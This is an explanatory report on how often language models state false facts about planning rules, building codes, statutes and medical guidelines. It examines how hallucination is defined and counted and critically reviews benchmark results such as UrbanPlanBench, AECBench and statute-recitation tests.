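# Wrong Facts and Uneven Recall When Language Models Are Used in Planning, Law and Medicine

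## What counts as a hallucination and how its rate is measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and town planners, lawyers and doctors use them to look up rules, draft documents and summarise records. The models' output is fluent, but some of it is false. Researchers call a falsehood presented as fact a hallucination.

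Models may make these errors more often on some kinds of facts than on others. A model can state correctly that a landlord has to return a tenant's deposit within 21 days and still cite the wrong subsection. Whether models generally get specific rules wrong more often than widely taught ideas is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what one counts as an error and how one counts errors.

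### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, then picks one, usually from among the most likely. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. If the text so far is "The landlord must return the deposit within", the model might give "21" a probability of 60%, "14" a probability of 15% and "30" a probability of 10% (made-up figures). The sentence continues just as smoothly whichever token the model picks, and the model doesn't look anything up during this process.

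The probabilities come from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. According to the review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), this training favours coherent text that fits its context but has no explicit mechanism for telling true statements from false ones.

Closed-book recall means answering from the model's weights alone, with no document or search tool. With retrieval, software finds documents that seem relevant and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. A closed-book answer can be no better than the model's memory. When retrieval is used, much depends on whether the search found the right passage and whether the model reported it faithfully, though the weights still shape what the model writes.

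### Work that turns on exact wording

Only people with a licence may practise law or medicine, and they owe their clients or patients a duty of care, a legal obligation to work with the skill reasonably expected of a competent member of the profession. Those who fall short may have to pay damages or may lose their licence. Licensing of town planners varies by country, but planners too apply rules that have the force of law.

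A principle here means a widely taught general idea that can be stated correctly in many wordings, such as that landlords should return deposits promptly. A provision is one numbered unit of a statute, regulation, code or guideline, with its exact content. For example, Section 1950.5 of the California Civil Code gives landlords 21 calendar days after the tenant leaves to return a deposit. A lawyer who writes "30 days" has stated a different rule, and a tenant who relies on it will wait nine days too long. Lawyers support statements about provisions with a pinpoint reference, which gives the exact subsection, paragraph or page where the reader can find the rule.

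### The definition and its hard cases

In planning, law and medicine, the hallucinations that matter are false statements of fact that a model presents as true, including invented sources and real sources credited with something they do not say. The same sentence may be classified differently under other definitions. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers who worked on summaries then applied it to anything the document did not support, true or not, and it later came to mean any fluent but false statement. In their example, a model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no address. A specialist in summaries might call that a hallucination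 because it contradicts the passage, while someone testing general knowledge might mark it correct.

Liu and colleagues want evaluators to make the standard explicit. The evaluator fixes a reference world W, which is whatever counts as true for the task, and a conflict policy P, which lays down which source wins when two disagree. The evaluator then splits the model's output y into separate claims and assigns each claim c the value true, false or unknown. The rule is:

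*y* hallucinates if and only if at least one claim *c* in *y* is false under W and P.

A claim that nobody can check counts as unknown and does not make the output a hallucination. In a closed-book test, the model is given none of W, but its output is still judged against W. For a legal question, the natural W is the law in force in the place and on the date the question concerns, and the official text takes precedence over every other source.

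An invented legal authority is easy to classify as a hallucination. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Such inventions get the publicity, but they seem to be uncommon when models cite legislation. In *Place Matters* (2025), Curran, Sporne and colleagues put 100 everyday legal problems to three models from late 2024 and asked each for an applicable law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Two of the researchers, both lawyers, compared the 900 answers with the actual legislation. Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that did not exist.

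The law was usually real, but the model got the pinpoint reference or the summary wrong. One model cited section 176(1) of the Crimes (Administration of Sentences) Act 1999 as giving a court the power to issue an arrest warrant for a Sydney defendant who absconds. That section lets an offender apply to the Supreme Court after the parole authority revokes an order. A reader who checks only that the Act exists will miss this misattribution.

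An answer that gives the right rule but cites the wrong subsection is harder to classify. In the California deposit example, the model gave the 21-day deadline correctly but cited subdivision (g)(1), when the deadline is in (h)(1). The citation is false, so it is a hallucination. Curran and colleagues agree but class it as minor, along with summaries that add harmless detail. They therefore report separate rates for answers with any hallucination (54%) and answers with a major one (36%).

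Medical answers can also be slightly wrong, and these errors can matter more than a stray letter. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a blind expert review of 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted. Five were wrong but none was fabricated, so a definition of hallucination limited to fabrication would miss all five. Two gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, and another raised a Class IIa recommendation to Class I, the strongest grade.

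Definitions of hallucination differ most over outdated facts, such as a rule that was right last year. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, judge a model against its training data and the user's input, and treat accuracy about the outside world as a separate concept, factuality. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris games, for the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo, it is wrong but has not hallucinated in their sense. They separate the two because the remedies differ. A model that invents things should decline more often, whereas one that is out of date needs newer documents. This distinction helps developers but not a client who acts on a repealed provision, so wrong-version errors count as hallucinations in this report. An answer that gives the old rule along with its date does not count, because it states nothing false.

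Giving another country's rule is a wrong-place error and is treated the same way. A statement may be true in Los Angeles but false as an answer about London, and which city is W depends on the question. If the user names no place and the model assumes one without saying so, the error seems more like an omission.

An omission is not a hallucination, because it contains no claim that could be false, but it can do as much harm. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recording or transcript of the consultation. One scribe repeatedly dropped the working diagnosis. In one case the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note recorded the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. Omissions made up 23.1% of the failures in this audit and 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier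 ones, so not counting them can remove most of an audit's findings. Some omissions do make a statement false, as when a model presents a list of exceptions to a rule as complete but leaves one out.

### Failures of memory and failures of reading

The scribes' errors illustrate another distinction, which *Hallucination to Truth* describes as factuality versus faithfulness. A scribe receives the whole consultation as input. In one consultation, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded 500 mg up to four times a day, half the prescribed maximum. This was an error of faithfulness, because the model misreported its input and did not need to recall any facts about paracetamol.

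Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. This is worrying for a clinic that uses scribes, but it doesn't measure how well models recall doses. A closed-book test likewise gives little evidence of how well a model summarises a lease. Faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy can even conflict, since a faithful summary of last year's regulation misstates this year's law if the rules have since changed.

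### Why published rates rarely compare

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a test measures. The choice of what to count can matter as much. If two legal memos have ten citations each and one of the twenty is false, the hallucination rate is 5% of citations but 50% of memos.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports hallucination rates per claim and per answer for eight legal question-answering systems that use retrieval. On the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, the system with the lowest rate per claim combined GPT-5 with a keyword search. Hallucinations made up 1.5% of its claims, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one. Answer length explains most of the gap. If each claim has an independent chance *p* of being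 false, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. This system averaged 17.9 claims per answer, which gives 24%, close to the observed 20.1%. A model that writes longer answers will therefore have a higher rate per answer even if its claims are just as reliable.

The ordinary count includes claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, some of which may be true. A stricter count includes only claims that the evidence contradicts. On the GDPR, GPT-5 with a different search method had the second-worst hallucination rate per answer under the ordinary count (36.2%) and the best under the strict one (5.3%). The strict figures call for some caution because, on the civil code used as the second test, several of them are higher than the ordinary figures. That could not happen if both counts used the same labels.

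**Abstentions.** A model that declines to answer, or says that none of the offered answers is correct, has abstained, and researchers disagree about where abstentions belong in the fraction. AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of 6,000 questions in fields that include law and health, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its makers, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tell each model to answer only if it is confident. They define the hallucination rate as

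*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

where *i* counts incorrect answers, *p* partly correct ones and *a* abstentions. Correct answers do not enter the formula at all. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Other fractions follow from the published figures (the last row leaves partly correct answers aside):

| | GPT-5 (high) | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
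| Correct, of all questions | 39% | 16% |
| "Hallucination rate" of Jackson and colleagues | 81% | 26% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 49% | 22% |
| Wrong, of answers given | about 56% | about 58% |

GPT-5 looks three times as bad by the official hallucination rate, but when the models do give an answer, their answers are almost equally reliable.

These models are no longer the leaders, but the measures still rank different models first. In a recent version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Carbon led the combined index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones per 100 questions. It scored 54, while the best score in the 2025 paper was 4.8. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis had listed the small model MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Under the formula,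 a model can get a rate this low by declining almost every question it cannot answer correctly, even if it can answer very few.

Other papers calculate the hallucination rate differently. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports it as a share of all questions, including those the model declined. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave sound answers to 38.8% of the questions, but their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7%, because Llama declined nearly a third of the questions and Gemma almost none. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts any answer that the model should have withheld for lack of evidence, even if the answer happens to be correct. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl and colleagues, 2024), the source of a much-quoted 58% rate for legal questions, counts abstentions as non-hallucinations.

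When measuring hallucination rates in law, Curran and colleagues let models reply that no written law applied and kept those replies in the denominator. For London, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave that reply 26 times in 100 and GPT-4o four times. Gemini's hallucination rate was 49%, lower than GPT-4o's 58%. Excluding those replies makes Gemini's rate the higher one, at 66% compared with 60% for GPT-4o.

**Multiple choice and free answers.** Exam-style tests offer a list of options, and a guess among four is right a quarter of the time. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 40 + 60/4 = 55%. Asked for a section number with no options, the same model would score little more than 40%, because a blind guess would almost never be right. Multiple-choice scores also don't measure how often a model invents an authority, because it can only pick from the list. Free answers, however,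 need a grader. The grader in AA-Omniscience accepts "25" as partly correct when the reference answer is 24.8, which would be too lenient for a statutory limit.

The measured hallucination rate depends partly on how strict the grader is. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by the research team of the vendor Augnito, tested two sets of grading instructions on AI-written notes from 100 consultations. A grading model that accepted only what the transcript explicitly contained found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. It counted "lisinopril" as a hallucination, for example, where the patient had used the brand name Zestril. A second grader, which had a medical knowledge base and was allowed to accept reasonable clinical inference, found a rate of 9.1%, and human annotators found 10.4%. Augnito has an interest in the lower figure, though counting the Zestril example as a hallucination is hard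 to defend.

Fox and colleagues, who had no product in the comparison, found a still larger effect. They gave the same model 1,295 suspected errors twice, with the same evidence each time. The model upheld 9.3% when told to reject any accusation it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to uphold whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes counted as having at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians later reviewed 13 accusations that the strict procedure had rejected and judged all 13 to be genuine errors. This suggests that the strict procedure undercounts errors, but the sample is tiny and the clinicians accepted nearly everything they saw.

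The measured hallucination rate also depends on which model grades the answers. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five models graded the answers of an AI dental hygiene coach. One grader flagged 3.5% of 200 answers as hallucinations, while another flagged 21.5% of the same answers. No expert had graded them, so it is unclear which model was more accurate.

### When the checking database sets the rate

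A computer can look up citations in a database faster than a person can check them by hand, but *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how far such automated checks can mislead. Ovcharov published the paper in June 2026 and heavily corrected it in August, and the corrected version criticizes the original in detail.

Volodymyr Ovcharov, of the Ukrainian company LEX AI, put 100 questions on Ukrainian law to four commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Mistral's Pixtral Large, and Amazon's Nova Pro and Nova Lite. He instructed them to cite specific statute articles. A program extracted the citations from the 400 answers and looked them up in a citation graph, a database that links court decisions to the articles they cite. An answer's score is the share of its citations that appear in the graph. If no decision in the graph cites an article, it counts as a hallucination.

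Ovcharov checked the same answers against two versions of the citation graph. The first, from May 2026, held about 467,000 citation records. The second, drawn from the same court register ten weeks later, held 331 million records from 58 million decisions. The share of citations that looked false fell from 15–21%, depending on the model, with the small graph to 0.1–1.1% with the large one. Claude Haiku 4.5 also dropped from first place to third, and family and labour law no longer looked like weak spots.

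The size of the graph is enough to explain the change. If the database has captured each citation record with probability *p*, an article that courts have cited *k* times appears in it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The small graph held roughly one record for every 700 in the large one, so an article with 5,000 citations is almost certain to appear, while one with 100 citations has about a 13% chance. A model was therefore likely to lose points when it cited law that courts seldom cite. Ovcharov simulated this thinning of the large graph without using any information about the models, and the simulated scores were within 0.018, on average, of those from the small graph.

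A separate register of legislation helped to settle which graph was more reliable. Ovcharov had used it to check 54 citations that the small graph rejected, and all 54 were real articles. The citations came from a fifth system, LEX AI's own retrieval product, which the corrected paper leaves out of the main comparison because it searches the same court decisions. One of its answers, on customs violations, cited Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, which are the chapter on that subject. The small graph contained none of them.

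Only four of 1,108 distinct citations failed the check against the large graph. Two were invented: Article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at Article 193, and Article 1522 of the Civil Code, which ends at Article 1308. The third was a real article that no decision in the graph cites. Ovcharov could not classify the fourth, Article 261 of the Labour Code. Its number is within the code's range, but no edition in the register includes it. Parliament may have repealed it, or the register may have a gap.

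This kind of check can still catch invented article numbers if the database is nearly complete. All four models came within 0.05 of their final scores only when the graph reached about 9.6 million records, twenty times the size of the small one. Ovcharov calls the result a high-precision detector, but four flags are weak evidence for that. The check also could not rank the models, because no two differed reliably at any graph size when Ovcharov resampled the 100 questions. A larger set of questions might separate them.

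This check misses most of the errors described earlier. A real article cited for the wrong proposition passes because it is in the graph, and so does an article that ceased to apply last year. Ovcharov defines tests for relevance and for whether the article was in force on the relevant date, but has run neither. The extraction program recognised only sixteen codes and the constitution, so an invented statute outside them would not have been counted. The 0.1–1.1% is therefore the share of recognisable article numbers missing from the database, and the share of citations that would mislead a lawyer could be much higher.

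## Planning knowledge: principles compared with regulations

Town planners need to know how cities work and what the law requires. China's licensing exam for planners tests these as separate subjects, which makes planning a convenient field for checking whether language models recall rules worse than principles. *UrbanPlanBench* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) turned the 2022 exam into a test for models and concluded that most of them do worse on regulations than on the other subjects, though its scores support this only weakly. The survey *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the conclusion, saying that models fall short of certified planners "especially in regulation-related tasks".

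### The planner exam

The test has 300 multiple-choice questions, 100 in each of three subjects. The fundamental principles questions cover theories of urban development, land use and spatial layout. The professional knowledge questions draw on eight related fields, including transport, economics and ecology. The management and regulations questions cover planning law, technical standards, approval procedures and professional ethics, so they test more than knowledge of provisions.

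In each subject, 80 questions have one correct answer among four options. The other 20 have two to four correct answers among five options, and the model must pick exactly the right set. There are 25 possible sets, so a guess succeeds 4% of the time. Guessing every answer in a subject would score 20.8% on average.

Human candidates need 60 correct answers in every subject, and only about 10% pass each year. Zheng and colleagues tested 25 models on the questions, mostly models from 2023 and 2024, without giving them the text of any law. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so no model could abstain. Only Qwen2-70B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, passed all three subjects.

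The published mean for management and regulations, 34.52%, does not match the paper's own list of scores, which gives 35.96%. The mean for professional knowledge is also slightly off. The table shows the published means and the recalculated ones:

| | Principles | Professional knowledge | Management and regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 models, as published | 38.24% | 44.16% | 34.52% |
| All 25 models, recalculated | 38.24% | 43.76% | 35.96% |
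| 13 English-primary models | 31.5% | 32.8% | 26.77% |
| 12 Chinese models | 45.6% | 55.7% | 45.92% |

The gap between principles and regulations is 3.7 points with the published means and 2.3 with the recalculated ones. Both gaps are small for a test of this size. A score of 38 out of 100 has a standard error of about five points, so a different set of similar questions could easily have changed it by that much. Averaging over 25 models reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because all the models answered the same questions.

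Fourteen models scored lower on regulations than on principles, nine scored higher and two scored the same. The best model, Qwen2-70B, scored 64 on regulations and 62 on principles. Most models did better on professional knowledge. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because its broad topics overlap more with ordinary training text.

According to the abstract, 70% of the models perform worse on regulations than on other parts of planning. The paper doesn't include the calculation, and 70% of 25 models would be 17.5. Regulations were the weakest of the three subjects for 14 models (56%). Twenty-one models (84%) scored lower on regulations than their average on the other two subjects, mainly because professional knowledge was easy. The 70% may come from the ten models that the researchers later trained further, seven of which had been weakest on regulations before that training. It may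 also be a rounding of 68%, the share of models that scored below 45% on both principles and regulations.

The exam is in Chinese and concerns Chinese law, and the models trained mainly on English did much worse than the Chinese ones in all three subjects. The scores listed by Zheng and colleagues put the English-primary models behind by 42% on regulations, 41% on professional knowledge and 31% on principles, as a share of the Chinese models' mean. This contradicts the paper's claim that the gap is peculiar to regulations, for which it gives gaps of only 8.9% and 1.8% in the other two subjects, measured the same way.

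The split by language matters for the hypothesis because any overall gap between regulations and principles comes from the English-primary models, which were probably trained on little Chinese planning law. Those models scored almost five points lower on regulations than on principles, while the Chinese models scored about the same on both.

Some of the individual scores also look unreliable. The scores for LLaMA3.1-70B match those of the much smaller LLaMA3-8B almost digit for digit, which suggests a copying error. GPT-4o-mini scored 30 on regulations in the main test and 37 when the team reran it as the baseline for a retrieval experiment. That seven-point difference for the same model and questions is larger than the gap emphasised in the abstract. Three early LLaMA models scored below chance on regulations, contrary to the statement in the text that every model clearly beat guessing.

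The extra training used more than 30,000 question-and-answer pairs from planning textbooks and earlier exams. It raised the ten models' mean score on regulations from 38.3% to 39.1%, while their mean score on principles fell from 40.7% to 39.7%. If the models scored poorly on regulations because they lacked knowledge of the rules, this amount of training did little to fix that.

### A second planning test

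In June 2026, Deng, Zhu and colleagues reported a different order in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* Their test, UPBench, has 405 questions in a Chinese and an American version. The material comes from Chinese exams, preparation for the American planners' certificate, and university courses. Of the 25 models tested, 22 were open models with at most 32 billion weights, and the others were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

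Planning governance, which includes law and regulation, had a mean score of 68.8%, compared with 67.6% for principles. Work across disciplines scored highest, at 69.3%, and planning practice lowest, at 65.6%. The differences are so small that governance and principles are best treated as tied.

Deng and colleagues also sorted the questions by the kind of thinking they require, using a scheme from education research that runs from remembering to evaluating. On governance questions, accuracy fell from 93.3% for remembering to 76.3% for applying. Remembering questions require the model to recognise a correct statement, while applying questions require it to solve a planning problem, such as working out which procedures a project must follow.

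The paper attributes the drop to "regulatory hallucination", meaning that models confidently make up specific requirements, blending rules from different places or periods. That would cover invented rules, wrong-place errors and wrong-version errors. However, accuracy fell similarly across all four areas together, from 89.6% to 76.2%. If invented rules were the cause, governance should have ended up below the other areas, but it ended up level with them. Each combination of area and level has only about 20 questions, so the 17-point drop amounts to three or four questions.

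The example of regulatory hallucination is weak. Question 243 is a true-or-false statement that towns often grow spontaneously, "without clear planning guidance". The correct answer is false, because Chinese policy does guide the growth of towns. The models that answered true misjudged a general statement but didn't invent a regulation. The paper also classifies the question under principles rather than governance. It lists the question as an applying question, but its description of the method uses nearly the same statement to illustrate analysis. The paper calls regulatory hallucination the most frequent failure but gives no count.

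Question 243 is in the English version of the test, but its answer depends on Chinese policy. The "U.S." scores may therefore measure knowledge of American planning law less well than their name suggests.

The abstract and the results are also inconsistent on factual recall. According to the abstract, models handle analysis better than recall, but in the results remembering has the highest mean of all five levels (89.6%), ahead of analysis (81.8%). The weak levels are understanding (55.3%) and evaluating (37.9%), and the question format probably matters a good deal here. Understanding questions have several correct options. Evaluating questions have no options, so the model must supply a term, such as "multiple nuclei model" for a city with several loosely connected centres. Analysis questions are true or false, so random guessing would average 50%.

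Question format had a large effect on scores in UrbanPlanBench. On regulations, the models averaged 42.9% when one option was correct and 8.2% when several were. The multiple nuclei model is standard textbook material. If small models usually fail to produce terms like it without a list of options, then multiple-choice scores overstate their recall of both principles and regulations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 91.1% on the American version of UPBench and 47.2% on the Chinese one. On the Chinese remembering questions it scored 40.7%, well below the 65.4% of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the smallest models tested. The authors suspect that Google's training data is mostly English. However, Gemini scored 84.0% on the Chinese analysis questions, so it could apparently read Chinese, and a fault in how the software extracted or graded its answers seems more likely. Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B show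 similar drops. The eight American models averaged 13.6 points higher on the American version than on the Chinese one, but without these three the gap is about three points.

The paper also corrects its own earlier figures. A chart compares the "original findings", whose means for the four areas ranged from 48.2% to 72.4%, with verified means that range from 65.6% to 69.3%. The original mean for planning practice was 17.4 points too low. The caption says that all four original means were too low, which can't be right, because 72.4% is higher than any of the verified means. Some of the text seems to predate the correction, since it still says models perform poorly on governance, which now ranks second of the four. The tie between governance and principles is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

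### Building codes

Building codes allow a better comparison, because they are mostly exact requirements. *AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on Chinese codes and design knowledge. Engineers wrote most of the 4,800 questions, and specialists with over ten years of experience reviewed them.

In three of the tasks, the model receives one worked example and then chooses among four options, with no code text to consult. In the first, it fills in the missing concept in a passage about design principles. In the second, it identifies what a provision requires. In the third, it identifies a requirement that the code sets out in a table.

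The table gives the mean scores and, after a correction for lucky guesses, an estimate of what the models knew:

| | Mean accuracy | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|
| Design principles | 83.6% | 78% |
| Code provisions | 68.6% | 58% |
| Provisions in tables | 45.3% | 27% |

The three tasks ranked in this order for all nine models. The gap between principles and provisions ranged from 5.7 points for DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model overall, to 20.8 points for QwQ-32B. This supports the hypothesis much more strongly than anything in the planning exams.

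A typical table question is about the highest ratio of compressive load to strength that the seismic code allows for a wall under given conditions. When Liang and colleagues supplied the tables' content in plain sentences, the mean score rose from 45.3% to 98.9%, so the models had understood the questions without knowing the numbers.

Two other tasks show a similar gap. The models chose the right technical term for a definition 97.3% of the time, but when given the exact words of a provision, they picked the code it came from only 73.9% of the time. A model may therefore recall a rule correctly but attribute it to the wrong code.

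Nobody matched the questions for difficulty. A model can often guess the missing concept in a passage on design from context, but nothing in a question about a wall indicates whether the limit is 0.5 or 0.6 (made-up figures). Wrong options that differ from the right one by a single digit are also harder to rule out. Part of the gap may therefore be due to the wrong options rather than the models' memory, though a planner or engineer who needs the number faces the same difficulty.

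Liang and colleagues also tested whether models could apply rules. When models had to choose a design decision that complied with the codes, they averaged 69.0%, practically the same as for identifying what a provision requires. In multiple-choice questions, then, applying a rule seems to have been no harder for them than knowing it. But in one case a model gave the correct seismic grade for a building when asked directly and repeatedly got it wrong when writing a full design proposal. Short questions may overstate how dependable a model is in the drafting work people use it for.

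The exact content of rules tends to sit below the level of the act. In South Korea's fire-safety law, an act states the general duty and delegates the details to a decree, which may pass them on to a rule and then to a technical standard. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) built 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each depend on two linked provisions. One asks which definition of floor area applies when deciding whether a storey counts as windowless, which can trigger a requirement for sprinklers. The fire-safety decree sets the test for a windowless storey, but the definition of floor area is in a decree under the Building Act.

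When given no text, five models scored between 56.3% and 66.6%, with GPT-4o the highest. These scores are close to the mean for provisions in the Chinese codes, but the study has no questions on principles for comparison. Chae and colleagues add that models trained on older text often state standards that a 2022 reform replaced. The study gives no count of these wrong-version errors.

### Tests of newer models

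Almost all of these scores come from models that newer ones have replaced, and few tests measure how well leading models know planning, zoning or building rules. *MMArch* (2026) sorts existing building-sector tests by type, and most of those it names concern reading drawings or doing project work. There appears to be no 2026 test of frontier models on English-language zoning law.

The closest substitute is *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), which tests models in English on Hong Kong's fire-safety code. The models included Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The last two are newer than any model in the other tests, though newer models have since overtaken all three. GPT-5 drafted the 500 questions, and two architects and a fire engineer corrected them.

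On the 400 multiple-choice questions, Grok-4 scored 90%, Gemini 3 Flash 89% and Claude Opus 4.5 86%. Grok-4 may have searched the web, so its score may not measure recall alone. The other two scores suggest an improvement over older models, but many of the questions may not require knowledge of the code. In one published example, an office tenant wants to send people fleeing a fire through a locked storeroom that contains paper and solvents. The correct option is to avoid the storeroom, which a careful person could work out without reading any regulations.

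A second version of the questions did not say that they were about Hong Kong. Scores fell in 12 of 14 runs, but only by 2.5 points on average. Models that relied on Hong Kong's specific rules should have lost more, unless they recognised the place from the wording. Most of the questions therefore probably test principles that many fire codes share.

The 100 open questions are a harder test of specific rules. One concerns a restaurant that has 80 guests and a main door that opens inwards. The code requires exit doors to open outwards in rooms or storeys for more than 30 people. Many people would say that an exit door should open outwards without knowing this rule, but a model can't answer reliably without the 30-person threshold.

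Local architects and fire engineers rated the answers of five models. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 65.9, and GPT-4.1 scored 57.6, barely ahead of the small open model Qwen2.5-7B with 57.4. Qiu and colleagues describe these scores as accuracy, but they are based on a points scale and are not percentages of correct answers. A fully accurate answer earns 100 points, one that cites a real but irrelevant clause 80, one that omits critical information 60, one with fabricated content 30, and one that fundamentally misunderstands the rule 0. Giving 80 points for an irrelevant clause is generous, because that error could send an architect to the wrong rule.

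The ratings are also fairly uncertain. Some raters became more sceptical once they knew that the text came from an AI. Qiu and colleagues say that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways. The experts disagreed so strongly on 32 of the 100 questions that the team left those questions out.

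## Recall of statutes by section number, version and place

Lawyers cite a rule by the statute's name, the section, often a paragraph within it, and the version in force on a given date. The multiple-choice tests of planning and building rules measure whether a model can pick the right rule from a list, but mostly not whether it can recall the rule's citation. To test that, researchers give a model a citation and ask for the text, or the reverse.

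### From the number to the text

*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) describes an early test that is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates GPT-4, to recite 530 sections of the US Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. They chose ten sections at random from each of the Code's 53 titles. GPT-3 recited none of them exactly. Its answers always read like federal statutes, with formal phrasing and often numbered subsections, but many gave the gist of a different section.

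To check whether GPT-3's recitations at least resembled the requested sections, the researchers compared each one with every section in the same title and ranked the sections by similarity. The requested section was the best match in 8 of the 530 cases (1.5%) and among the best five in 25 (4.7%). They also scaled the requested section's rank from 0 (best match) to 1 (worst). A model that ignored the section number would average 0.5, and GPT-3 averaged 0.48, so the section number had almost no effect on the text it produced.

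GPT-3 did better when given the text of a section and asked to identify it. It named the right title and section 13% of the time, and the right title but wrong section another 50%. Of the wrong section numbers, 100 were within nine of the right one. It did much better on nine sections central to working out a person's income tax, naming the right title and section for eight of them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues suggest that people discuss those sections online far more than most federal law, though nine sections are too few to prove much.

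A few recent models recite statutes far better. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, gave 32 models the name of a German statute and a section number, and asked for the exact wording of the current version. One test set contains the 100 provisions cited most often in the reference solutions to 81 practice exam cases in public law. The other contains the 100 provisions that appear in the most German court decisions. The models also wrote a full legal opinion on each of the 81 cases, without legal texts to consult.

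| | Recitation, exam provisions | Recitation, court-cited provisions | Essay score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.54 | 89.97 | 76.42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.92 | 69.83 | 67.10 |
| Mistral Large | 56.46 | 50.54 | 37.84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.74 | 17.41 | 34.81 |
| Median of the 32 models | 20.6 | 17.1 | 30.2 |

Only Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored above 57 on either set. Claude ran inside an agent program that added its own instructions, which may have affected its scores. The logs show, however, that it had no access to anything beyond the question.

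The recitation scores measure word overlap, using a formula called ROUGE-L. A program finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that series has *k* words and the two texts have *m* and *n*, the score is 100 × 2*k* / (*m* + *n*), which gives 100 for a perfect recitation.

Suppose a provision reads "The landlord shall return the deposit no later than 21 calendar days after the tenant vacates." A model that recites it with "30" in place of "21" gets 15 of 16 words right and scores 94 out of 100 on word overlap. A model that answers "Tenants get their deposit back within 21 days of leaving" states the rule correctly but scores 23, because it shares only "deposit", "21" and "days" with the provision. Word overlap therefore measures how well a model remembers the wording. A client needs the correct deadline or amount, which the score doesn't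 show.

GPT-5-mini's score of 21.74 could reflect accurate paraphrases, text from a neighbouring section or invented text. Paraphrase is plausible because the instructions allowed a detailed summary where a model could not reproduce the wording. Claude could hardly have scored 89.97 without having memorised most of the text. But these provisions are among the most cited in German law, so the result is weak evidence of how well Claude remembers obscure ones.

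Models that recited provisions better also wrote better opinions. The rank correlation between recitation and essay score was 0.92 for the exam provisions and 0.81 for the court-cited provisions, where 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both tasks. Part of this correlation arises because strong models are better at most things. After Zubaer and colleagues controlled for a general index of model capability, the correlations fell to 0.75 and 0.64.

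They don't claim that knowing the wording improves the essays, and there are reasons to doubt that it does much. Supplying the provisions cited in the reference solutions raised the scores of seven models by only 2 to 6 points. Mistral Large recited the exam provisions far better than GPT-5-mini, yet its essays scored only three points higher. Three AI graders scored the essays by comparing them with the same reference solutions that supplied the exam provisions, and no human examiner has marked them.

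### From the text to the number

The largest test of whether models can recall where a provision appears in a statute covers Chinese law. For *CLAW*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected all 306 national statutes in 424 versions and split them into 64,849 entries, some as small as a single subparagraph. They tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, without legal databases or web search. In one task, the model receives the name and year of a statute and the text of a provision, and must give the article, paragraph and subparagraph numbers.

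The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 56.1% and DeepSeek-R1 at 55.8%. Qwen2.5-Max was fourth with only 24.1%. All four are Chinese, and every non-Chinese model scored lower. OpenAI's o1 came last, partly because it often answered that it could not tell.

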